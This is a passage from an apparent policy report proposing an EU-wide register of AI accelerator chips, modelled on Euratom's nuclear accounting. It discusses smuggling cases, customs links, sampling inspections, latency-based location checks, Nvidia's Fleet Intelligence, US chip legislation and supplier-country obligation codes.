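This would at least force every chain to end at a registered site. Investigators already have other reasons to look at such chains. In a VAT fraud case involving electronic equipment, police searched 16 places in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, according to the Polish Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *European Investigation*. The case is about unpaid tax, not missing chips, but it involves the same kind of goods and several of the same countries.

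Smugglers can also avoid attention by dividing a large order among many buyers. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* summarises an investigation of customs data by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Yle found that more than 300 companies had supplied Nvidia products to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, most of them only once. Several shipments of sanctioned goods passed through EU countries. The products may include much more than AI accelerators, but the pattern suggests that those running a register can't treat small, occasional buyers as harmless.

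Small firms should therefore have to confirm each delivery, even if they have few other duties. They would only need to open a link in an email and scan a barcode with a phone. If a dealer split a large order among 100 new customers, the register would then show 100 deliveries from one dealer within a few weeks. The software could add up each dealer's sales to small holders over 12 months, as Euratom does with repeated small shipments to another country, and alert the authorities if the total exceeded a set limit.

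It could also check whether a purchase fits the buyer's line of business. In one American case, the alleged buyer of the chips was a property company that had never completed a property deal, EconoTimes reports. Finnish customs investigated a firm suspected of selling about €2.7 million of electronic components to Russia, according to Duane Morris' *Finland* (2025). The firm had previously worked in wooden art and tourism, the Helsinki Times reports. Many honest companies change their business, so a mismatch would justify a phone call or a visit but not a fine.

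### Out through a second member state

The Finnish firm allegedly sent some of its goods to Russia through other EU countries. A Dutch dealer could similarly sell 64 accelerators to a Polish company that then exports them to the United Arab Emirates. The Polish company would file its export declaration with Polish customs, and today the Dutch licensing office would probably never learn of the export.

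A register could close this gap if customs computers could consult it. Customs declarations already have room for references to licences, and the EU's "single window" for customs already lets customs computers check some permits, such as those for fluorinated gases used in refrigeration, in databases that other authorities run. An export of accelerators could work like this:

1. The Polish company files an export notice in the register, with the serial numbers, the foreign buyer and the destination. The software checks that the accelerators are in the company's account and issues an export reference.
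2. The company enters this reference in its customs declaration.
3. The customs computer sends the register the reference, the exporter's identification number, the number of machines and the destination. It releases the goods only if these details match the notice.
4. When the goods leave the EU, the customs office at the border sends the date of exit to the register. The software then removes the accelerators from the Polish account.

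The export notice should give the number of servers as well as the number of accelerators, since customs would count eight machines, while the register would list 64 chips. The accelerators should stay in the Polish account until they leave the EU, so that a company can't clear its account by declaring an export and keeping the goods. If no exit date arrived within a few weeks, the software would raise an alarm.

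This link would catch some chips before anyone knew they were missing. If a thief sold the missing server to an exporter in Bulgaria, the software would reject the export notice, because the server's eight accelerators were still recorded as in transit to Poland. The link would also help licensing offices in different countries work together. If the Dutch office suspected the dealer, it could flag the serial numbers, and the Polish authorities would see the flag before the goods left.

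A smuggler can avoid all this by lying about a shipment's contents. Commodity codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so customs computers can't identify which declarations should have an export reference. The law could require every exporter of data-processing machines to state whether they contain registered accelerators. That would make lying easier to punish but no easier to detect. Engadget's *Texas authorities have made multiple arrests in an NVIDIA GPU smuggling operation* reports that a group accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs used false paperwork, misclassified the goods and removed Nvidia's labels. EconoTimes adds that the goods were allegedly relabelled at a Houston warehouse with an invented brand name, Sandkyan. In such a case, the register would help only afterwards, when the exporter would have to explain at the next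 count why accelerators still in its account were missing.

The declaration can also be accurate when the goods leave and become misleading later. In another of the American cases, EconoTimes reports, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore, where exports didn't require a licence at the time, and looked valid on departure. Notebookcheck describes a Taiwanese case in which some servers allegedly reached Chinese customers through Indonesia and Japan. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized AI servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, on what they believe was a smuggling route, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026). An EU register would record such chips as properly exported. At most, foreign police who supplied the serial numbers could use it to identify the exporter and the declared buyer.

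AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, but the figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to one million. Europe's share is even less clear. In November 2026, the United States announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. If smuggling through those countries becomes harder, some smugglers may try European routes.

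None of these cases involves accelerators that disappeared between two member states. This is only weak evidence that such disappearances don't happen, because at present hardly anyone would notice one.

### One database or twenty-seven

The EU could run the register as one central database, as Euratom does with its nuclear accounts, or link 27 national databases, as it does for excise goods.

A central database would be faster, though not by much when everything works. Both companies would write to the same record, so the software could match their entries immediately. With linked databases, the Dutch system would have to send the notice to the Polish system and wait for a reply, which might take seconds or minutes. Checking that a serial number isn't already in use is a bigger problem. A central database needs one search, while linked databases would have to search all 27 systems each time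 and could miss a duplicate if one was offline.

Confidentiality is the best argument for linked national databases. A central list of the location of every accelerator in the EU would be valuable to thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services, and a single break-in could expose it all. A break-in at a national database would expose that country's sites, plus the sites in other countries that had sent chips to its companies or received chips from them. However, 27 systems are harder to protect than one, and some countries would have less money and fewer specialists to protect theirs. Governments already trust the European Commission with the details of their nuclear plants. Under the Commission's safeguards regulation, that information is covered by the Commission's security rules, and the preamble says the Commission should make every effort to protect commercial secrets.

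If a central database failed, nobody in the EU could open or close a transfer. With national databases, a failure in Poland's would stop only transfers to, from and within Poland, although the system connecting the databases could still bring them all down. Either design would need a fallback, such as a batch of reference codes that companies could use offline and report later, as traders in excise goods do with paper documents. A smuggler might wait for an outage, so the software should check transfers made offline first when it came back.

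A corrupt official with enough access to a central database could delete the whole record of a transfer. With linked databases, the Dutch and Polish systems would each have a copy, so deleting both would take two people in two countries. A central database could get similar protection by sending each national authority a daily copy of the entries for its own sites.

A mixed design is probably best. A central index would contain only each accelerator's serial number, site account code and status, such as in transit or exported. National databases would hold the company names, addresses and contact details behind the codes. The index would be enough for the matching rule, the balance equations and the check on export declarations. Someone who stole it would learn that an account with a certain code had 5,992 accelerators, but would also have to break into the Polish database to find the building.

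## Checking the hardware against the register

Every entry in the register can look correct even if a company confirms a delivery it never received or moves servers without reporting it, so somebody has to compare the entries with the hardware. The holder can count its own stock, an inspector can visit and check a sample, and a computer can test a chip's identity and rough location over the internet.

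### The holder's own count

In a physical inventory, the holder lists every accelerator on its premises on a given date and compares the serial numbers with its site account. The count needs a cut-off time, because a server that leaves halfway through would otherwise look missing. A company with several sites should inventory them all on the same day, so that it can't move hardware between sites, relabel it and count it twice.

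Much of the checking could be automatic. Management software can already read the serial numbers of the accelerators in a running server, so a large operator could produce a list every night. Staff would only need to scan spare parts and sealed boxes by hand. The register's rules could therefore require a count every three months without much extra work, whereas Euratom allows up to 14 months between counts.

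The holder's count mostly finds honest mistakes, because a company that has sold accelerators to a smuggler will leave them on the list. But the company has then signed a false statement about particular serial numbers on a particular date, which an inspector can check.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

Checking 10,000 accelerators one by one could take weeks. A random sample is much quicker, and the inspector can work out beforehand how large it should be:

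n = (1 − b^(1/M)) × (N − (M − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of chips to check, N is the number that should be there and M is the number missing. The inspector must also choose b, the acceptable risk that the sample contains none of the missing chips. The formula is a standard approximation, which vets also use to decide how many animals in a herd to test for a disease.

If the inspector checks n of N accelerators, each missing one has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all M are left out is about (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives n = N × (1 − b^(1/M)). The formula subtracts (M − 1)/2 from N as a small correction, because each missing accelerator left out of the sample makes the others slightly more likely to be in it.

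For a 95% chance of detection, b is 0.05. If 100 accelerators are missing from a site with 10,000, the formula gives:

n = (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) × (10,000 − 49.5) ≈ 0.0295 × 9,950.5 ≈ 294

If only ten are missing, the inspector has to check about 2,590.

| Missing out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Checks for a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 | 7 |
| 100 | 294 | 69 |
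| 10 | 2,590 | 670 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 5,000 |

Sampling detects large losses well but often misses small ones. One visit with 69 checks would have about a 50% chance of exposing a company that had sold 100 accelerators. That may still be enough to deter a company, especially if the inspector comes back. Four separate visits of this kind would raise the chance to about 94%.

In practice, inspectors would probably pick whole servers. If 12 of the site's 1,250 servers are missing, the formula gives a sample of 275 servers for the same 95% chance of detection. Testing all eight accelerators in each sampled server would also give inspectors about a 92% chance of noticing if someone had taken one board from each of ten servers.

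These figures assume that the inspector recognises a missing accelerator when it comes up in the sample. Labels aren't enough, as the alleged dummies in the Super Micro case showed, so the inspector should also check each selected accelerator's key. The inspector also has to pick the sample from the register's list, because the holder would leave missing machines out of its own list. To find unregistered accelerators, the inspector has to pick some servers in the hall and look them up in the register.

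Audits also work better when they are a surprise, because a holder that knows the date can move incriminating hardware out of the building before the auditors arrive. It could also borrow servers to replace missing ones, although their keys wouldn't match the register. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the American bill for proposing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

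### Timing a reply

An inspector's visit shows nothing about the months before the next one. A remote check could run every day. IAPS has set out a method that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message, which in simplified form works like this:

1. The register's operator rents servers in known places, known as landmarks.
2. A landmark sends the accelerator a random number and starts a clock.
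3. The accelerator signs the number with its secret key, and the ordinary processor beside it sends the reply.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because a busy network can only slow a reply down.
6. Software turns the time into a maximum distance and combines the results from several landmarks.

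Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

The accelerator may be much closer than this maximum. Cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and every millisecond the accelerator takes to sign the number adds 100 km to the maximum. The reply time can therefore show that the accelerator is nearby, but not that it is far away.

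This check would catch a smuggler who relayed a server's messages from China through a Polish address. Beijing is about 7,000 km from Warsaw, so a landmark in Warsaw would wait at least 70 milliseconds for a reply. An inspector could run the same test on site with a laptop, and the delay would be easy to detect if a dummy server in the room were passing messages to a real one in China.

### Three milliseconds from Luxembourg

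Suppose a landmark in Luxembourg City receives a reply after 3 milliseconds. The accelerator must be within about 300 km.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | Countries at least partly in range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | Luxembourg, Belgium, France, Germany |
| 2 ms | 200 km | As above, plus the Netherlands |
| 3 ms | 300 km | As above, plus Switzerland |

At 3 milliseconds the accelerator could be in Paris, Brussels, Frankfurt, Rotterdam or Basel. Since Basel is in Switzerland, this reply alone doesn't prove that the accelerator is in the EU. A second landmark in Amsterdam can rule out Switzerland, all of which is more than 500 km away. If that landmark also gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the accelerator must be in the EU, though it could still be in any of five member states.

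The result depends heavily on geography. A 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Madrid can only come from Spain, because Portugal is more than 200 km away.

A landmark inside the data centre could narrow the location much further. A reply after 0.1 milliseconds would place the accelerator within 10 km, though accelerators may not be able to sign that quickly. The holder could also move the landmark along with the servers, so other landmarks would have to keep checking its location.

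The same limit causes more serious problems at the EU's external border. Google has a data centre at Hamina in Finland, about 40 km from Russia and 130 km from Helsinki. A landmark in Helsinki can't get a reply from Hamina in less than about 1.3 milliseconds. The Russian mainland begins about 160 km from Helsinki, so any reply that takes longer than 1.6 milliseconds could also have come from Russia. To rule out Russia, the network and the accelerator together would have to add less than 0.3 milliseconds to the theoretical minimum, which is unlikely.

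For sites like this, IAPS suggests a denser network of landmarks or satellite positioning. Ordinary GPS is precise to within a few metres outdoors, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Galileo, the EU's own satellite system, offers signals that a receiver can authenticate. The operator would have to install an antenna, and the signals would show only the antenna's location, so checking the register would still require a timed reply to tie the accelerators to the antenna.

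Radio signals also travel through air about 50% faster than light through fibre. A smuggler with a private microwave link could make an accelerator seem closer than it was, so a cautious limit would be 150 km per millisecond instead of 100. The 2-millisecond reply to Madrid could then come from Portugal after all. IAPS considers attacks with special links possible but expensive.

### How accurate the method is in practice

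Researchers can get a tighter estimate by measuring how long messages between landmarks usually take and setting a limit that holds for about 95% of these measurements. This estimate is probable rather than certain, and it is easier to cheat. A smuggler could lease "dark fibre" (unused cable), which carries messages faster than the congested public internet, but still could not beat the limit set by the speed of light in fibre.

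The best European evidence that IAPS cites is a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, which located computers with a median error of under 100 km using 80 landmarks. An American test achieved similar precision with 450 landmarks. At least half the estimates in the European study were therefore within 100 km, but some were presumably much further off. An error of 100 km would do no harm for an accelerator in Madrid, but it would put one in Luxembourg, which is only about 80 km long, in the wrong country. IAPS calls the method accurate enough to enforce export controls, but that mostly requires distinguishing permitted countries from places like China, not Luxembourg from Belgium.

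Those trials tested ordinary computers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia H100s, using landmarks on Google's cloud. This is good evidence that accelerators can take part in such a check, but it doesn't show how precisely the check can locate them.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. IAPS first estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million would buy only a few dozen AI servers, and an EU-only system would need fewer landmarks.

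Daily timing could also reveal unreported moves. If a company drove five servers from Rotterdam to Poznań without updating the register, the shortest reply time to a Dutch landmark might rise from 1 millisecond to at least 8. The software would detect the change even if it couldn't tell which country the servers were now in. A move from Rotterdam to Antwerp, about 80 km away, might not stand out from normal variation. Network changes can also lengthen reply times, so IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip. The register's operator could then ask the company whether it had moved anything.

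### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. A data centre operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends GPU data to Nvidia's cloud. According to TechSpot, the operator can then see its hardware on a dashboard, including the physical location of GPUs in use. Nvidia says the program shows that the hardware is genuine by signing evidence with certificates stored on the device. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location partly from communication delays.

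Nvidia originally presented the software as an optional service for managing data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and several are European. The software would let neoclouds prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the US export control agency. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are still there.

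The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide estimate. It shows only servers whose owners have installed the program and enrolled them, so finding accelerators that a company never enrolled would require comparing its list with a full list from the register.

Another gap is that the service can monitor the H100 generation but can check the identity of only the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The demonstration reported by Transformer used H100s, so this limit probably comes from the service rather than the chips.

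The EU could accept Nvidia's signed evidence of a GPU's identity for its register, but it would need its own landmarks for checking location and a standard that also worked for AMD's and Google's accelerators. Otherwise, it would depend on Nvidia, the largest seller of the chips, to report where they were.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some kind of check on exported AI chips. Rehman quotes the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. The mechanism would have to show, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

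The department could choose on-site audits, statements from companies or timed messages, so the law might not lead to automatic location checks. It would also cover re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it could apply to an American chip that moved from Rotterdam to Poznań. But its purpose is to keep chips out of countries such as China, and that doesn't require knowing whether a chip is in the Netherlands or Poland.

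In March 2026, Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "untested" and possibly infeasible. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had told him it could implement them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

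Nvidia has also changed its position on smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

As of 5 December 2026, the bill hadn't become law. Congressional leaders planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing had already denounced in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill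 every year for more than half a century, but lawmakers can still drop or weaken individual measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65% chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing.

### Security and privacy

Some critics fear location checks would give outsiders a way into the hardware. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company said its GPUs had no "kill switches" or backdoors and that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that a location check needs neither. An accelerator can sign a random number without giving the register any control over the accelerator.

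The objection is much stronger against slowing down or disabling chips that fail the check, which IAPS raises as a possible incentive to comply. A network fault could then stop a hospital's servers. An EU register wouldn't need this power, because the authority running it could send an inspector instead.

Even without a kill switch, operators would take on some risk. Firewalls usually block messages from unknown computers, so data centres would have to make an exception for the landmarks. An operator could limit this risk by putting a single machine between the landmarks and its other servers, as long as that machine added little delay.

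The timing itself raises less of a privacy problem, because it reveals only a rough area and the register already has the address. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including power use and how busy each GPU is. A competitor could learn a lot from that data, so an EU check should collect only the signature and the reply time.

Transformer also mentions the concern that foreign customers would distrust tracked American chips and buy from Huawei instead. In the EU, a buyer would gain nothing by switching if the law applied to every manufacturer's accelerators. The law might still lead some companies to rent computing power outside the EU, which the register wouldn't cover.

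### Chips that are offline or in storage

Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and chips in a warehouse have no power, so chips in either place cannot reply to a landmark. A smuggler could therefore claim that accelerators already in another country were in storage.

IAPS proposes that owners report when they take chips offline, resell them or scrap them. An EU register could also limit how long accelerators may stay offline before the holder has to connect them or accept a visit. At a site with no internet connection, the inspector could bring a laptop and test them over the local network. In a warehouse, the inspector could switch on a few accelerators and put numbered seals on the other boxes, as nuclear inspectors do with containers. On the next visit, the inspector would only need to check the seals, unless one had been broken.

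The remote check would also leave inspectors with far fewer accelerators to check. Suppose 9,200 of a site's 10,000 accelerators give valid, fast replies and 800 are offline. If 100 are missing, they should be among the 800. By the sampling formula, inspectors would then need to check 23 of the 800, instead of 294 of the 10,000, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If ten are missing, they would need to check 206 instead of 2,590.

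The inspector should still test a few of the accelerators that replied, in case someone has extracted their keys. But holders would have a good reason to keep their accelerators online, because the inspector would then have fewer to look for. Companies do respond to such incentives. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new American rules another hurdle, but would install Nvidia's software if it helped those customers get approval to buy GPUs.

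## Conditions that supplier countries attach to chips

Almost every advanced accelerator in the EU relies on American technology, and the United States restricts where such chips may go after the first sale. A company that buys a used server has to rely on the seller's paperwork to learn which restrictions apply. Supplier countries also attach conditions to uranium, but Euratom records them as a code for each batch, and the code stays with the uranium when it moves to another member state.

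### Codes for uranium

Countries often export uranium under nuclear cooperation agreements. According to the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024), these agreements typically require the buyer to use the material only for peaceful purposes, keep it under safeguards, protect it physically and ask before sending it on to certain other countries. The World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015), an industry report, names the United States, Canada and Australia as the countries whose conditions matter most.

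When such uranium arrives in the EU, the operator gives it the obligation code that the European Commission has assigned to that agreement. Commission rules require the code in monthly reports, in the results of each physical inventory and in notices of planned exports. If a Swedish factory sends a Finnish company uranium that carries Canadian conditions, both report the code, so the conditions enter the Finnish account at the same time as the uranium.

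The code doesn't show where the uranium was mined. Uranium from Namibia, for example, can acquire American conditions if a plant in the United States enriches it. The World Nuclear Association compares obligations to flags, and a batch can collect several obligations as it passes through different countries. The IAEA has no part in enforcing them.

### Mixing and swapping

Operators may mix uranium with different codes unless an agreement forbids it. Because the batches cannot be separated afterwards, Euratom needs rules for dividing the supplier countries' conditions across the mixture.

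Suppose a fuel factory in Sweden mixes 600 kg of uranium powder under American conditions with 400 kg of the same powder under none, then sends half the mixture to a factory in Germany. Under the proportionality principle, the share of material under American conditions is the same in the product as in the ingredients, so 300 kg of the 500 kg in Germany counts as American. The same rule applies to waste and losses, so if 10 kg stuck in the pipes, 6 kg of it would count as American.

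The German factory's operator would prefer not to track American conditions, and a factory in Spain has 300 kg of identical powder with no conditions attached. Under the equivalence principle, the two factories can exchange codes without moving the powder. The two quantities must match in weight, enrichment, and physical and chemical form, among other things.

| | Sweden | Germany | Spain | Total with American conditions |
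| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before mixing | 600 of 1,000 kg | none | 0 of 300 kg | 600 kg |
| After the shipment | 300 of 500 kg | 300 of 500 kg | 0 of 300 kg | 600 kg |
| After the swap | 300 of 500 kg | 0 of 500 kg | 300 of 300 kg | 600 kg |

The American total never changes, although the conditions now apply to powder in Spain that may have no connection with the United States.

Real swaps can be much larger. A sample entry in the European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) shows two sites exchanging codes on 325 tonnes of depleted uranium, in mirror-image reports dated the same day. According to the World Nuclear Association, companies swap codes because a reactor operator may not have enough uranium with one code for a whole batch of fuel, and because plants that reprocess spent fuel prefer each bundle to have a single set of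 conditions.

Some plants mix material so often that separate codes would clutter every report. With the Commission's permission, they can use pool accounting. The Swedish factory would report its remaining 500 kg under a single pool code and send a separate monthly report listing 300 kg with American conditions and 200 kg without. The World Nuclear Association compares this to a bank, which doesn't return the same notes that a customer deposited.

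An operator has to apply to the Commission for a swap and give reasons. As of 2015, the United States, Canada and Australia had given general permission for swaps within the EU. Swaps with other countries needed consent case by case and were very rare.

Swaps can also look suspicious to outsiders. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* reports that in 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the German company Nukem had set out to avoid controls on Australian material. The allegations involved "flag swaps" between Australian uranium and material from elsewhere.

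### When the supplier has to agree

A shipment of nuclear material from Sweden to Spain doesn't need American consent. Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), its treaty with the United States, bars either side from using it to impede the free movement of nuclear material within the Community. Consent to a transfer matters only when the material leaves for a third country.

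Even then, the operator may not need to ask each time. The two sides exchange lists of countries to which low-enriched uranium may go, and consider other destinations case by case. Neither side may remove a country from its list without consultation or for commercial advantage. Some activities within the EU, such as enriching American uranium to more than 20%, do need the supplier's agreement, but these conditions concern what an operator does with the material, not which member state it is in.

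The agreement with Australia works in much the same way. The text in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2011)243* (2011) protects free movement within the Community and requires Australia's written consent for transfers beyond it, except to countries on an agreed list. The Commission argued, among other things, that the agreement would treat all member states and their companies equally.

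These terms were hard to get from the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council concerning the conclusion of an agreement* (1995) describes fifteen formal negotiating sessions, starting in March 1992. A 1978 American law had tightened the requirements for nuclear exports, and the Europeans feared that Washington would expand its right to veto what they did with material they already had. In 1994 the EU held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium, and about 106 tonnes of it (31%) was subject to American conditions.

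The Commission obtained advance consent for many exports and some protection against later changes in American law. The United States also agreed to end its separate nuclear agreements with Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

In return, the member states share responsibility. If one seriously breaches the agreement, the United States may suspend cooperation with the whole Community, but it must first consult and allow time to correct the problem.

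### Ten member states and seventeen

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into groups of countries and placed EU member states in different groups. Ten member states could buy advanced AI chips without limits: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were among about 120 countries that faced restrictions, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

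For most of those countries, the basic limit was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027. Small orders didn't count towards it, and some large companies could apply for separate allowances. A single planned AI Gigafactory, with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, would have exceeded the basic limit of any of the 17 countries.

Free movement would have made these limits very hard to enforce. Suppose Poland had used up its allowance and a Polish company wanted another 5,000 H100s. A German reseller could have bought them without a limit and delivered them to Poland the next day. The move would still have needed an American licence, because the rule covered re-exports. But the shipment wouldn't have gone through customs, and the German authorities couldn't normally have demanded a licence for it. The US export agency would have had to find out from a tip-off or an audit. The Polish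 company could also have rented the chips over the internet and left them in Germany.

An EU register would have made the American limits easier to enforce, because its national totals would have shown when a country such as Poland exceeded its limit. The governments of the 17 member states subject to those limits might well have opposed a register for that reason.

The European objections were mostly about unequal treatment. In a joint statement, commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limitations. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the single market into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. They debated the rule with the Commission on 11 February 2025 but didn't vote on a resolution.

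The EU also had public money at stake. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), five of the nine supercomputers that the EU had commissioned were in restricted countries, and three more were planned in Greece, Poland and Hungary. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, said he couldn't think of a reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg.

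The limits never applied in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier" status.

### Chip purchases and Pax Silica

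In a joint statement on trade with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It would also work with the United States to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from reaching "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

If each accelerator cost $40,000, including its share of a server, $40 billion would buy a million. The statement doesn't specify the security requirements or mention a register, but the EU could offer a register as one measure, and it would apply equally to all 27 member states.

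In April 2026 EU governments were divided over joining Pax Silica, the alliance on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. Their main concern was that new American export controls on chips could fragment the single market, according to Bertuzzi's *EU splits on US-led initiative* (2026).

France was among the strongest sceptics of joining, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). France and several other countries wanted to know whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were in favour because they wanted the EU to present a united front to Washington. This was becoming urgent because Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own. After checking with the US State Department, the Commission assured governments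 that the declaration wasn't legally binding and wouldn't interfere with EU decisions.

The Commission signed on to Pax Silica for the EU in June, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that Germany and the Netherlands joined at about the same time.

Because the declaration isn't binding, it gives the EU much less protection than the nuclear agreement does. If the United States used the nuclear agreement to block uranium shipments between Germany and Poland, the EU could demand consultations and, if those failed, suspend or end the agreement. Arbitration would require both sides' consent. Pax Silica gives the EU no comparable rights if the United States divides the member states into groups again.

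### From Rotterdam to Poznań under American law

American export law treats the Netherlands and Poland as separate countries, so a Dutch company that sends Nvidia accelerators to Poland is re-exporting them, even though the chips were made in Taiwan and never left the EU after they arrived.

A re-export doesn't always need a licence. After the United States dropped the January 2025 rule, its chip controls of October 2023 still applied. These required licences for advanced accelerators going to China, Russia and some other countries, none of them in the EU. They also required a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, wherever the buyer was. The Dutch company could therefore normally sell to an independent Polish company without a US licence, but not to the Polish subsidiary of a Chinese company. The five countries for which the United States announced new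 licence requirements in November 2026 are all outside the EU.

Another American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A move from Rotterdam to Poznań could therefore need a licence only because of the Polish data centre's customers. The register wouldn't show this, because it wouldn't list customers.

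The EU can't do much to stop the United States from changing its chip export rules. The EU treaties prevent the Dutch government from requiring a licence for ordinary trade with Poland, but they don't bind the United States. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, but it covers some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, not chip controls. If a future US administration restricted chip exports to Poland again, a Dutch company selling chips there would have to comply or risk American fines and the loss of its supplies.

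### A code for each chip

An obligation code would be simpler for chips than for uranium, because each accelerator keeps its own serial number and conditions. If a data centre put 600 accelerators with American conditions in the same hall as 400 without them, the register would need neither proportionality nor pool accounting.

Euratom has little experience of putting codes on machines. Its agreement with the United States also covers complete reactors, and a 2024 Council of the European Union draft of the new safeguards regulation would have included such items in the accounts. The stated reason was that the Commission must send suppliers notices of transfers and yearly inventories. The final regulation covers only nuclear material. The UK government, by contrast, says it notifies its partners of equipment exports and imports under agreements of this kind and sends them annual summaries.

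In a chip register, the code could work like this:

| Event | What happens to the code |
| --- | --- |
| Import | The importer enters the code and the number of any licence |
| Sale to another member state | The software shows the buyer the code and copies it to the buyer's account |
| Repair | The faulty accelerator keeps its code, and the replacement arrives with its own |
| Export to a country on an agreed list | The customs computer releases the goods |
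| Export to any other country | The customs computer holds the goods until the supplier country agrees |
| Destruction | The code ends with the accelerator |

At present, the warning about export licences is only in the seller's papers, which the third or fourth owner may never see. With a code in the register, a Czech firm buying a used server could check the conditions before paying, and would find it harder to claim later that it hadn't known about them.

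An accelerator could have several codes, for instance if Taiwan also attached conditions to chips made there. The exporter would then have to meet the conditions for every code.

Companies might still ask for swaps. Suppose a company has 500 H100s in Spain that it may export to Brazil and 500 in Germany that it may not. If it wanted to export the German ones, exchanging the codes would save it a lorry trip. It would be safer not to allow swaps, because the trip is cheap compared to the chips and a smuggler could use swaps to move an inconvenient condition onto a chip that had already disappeared.

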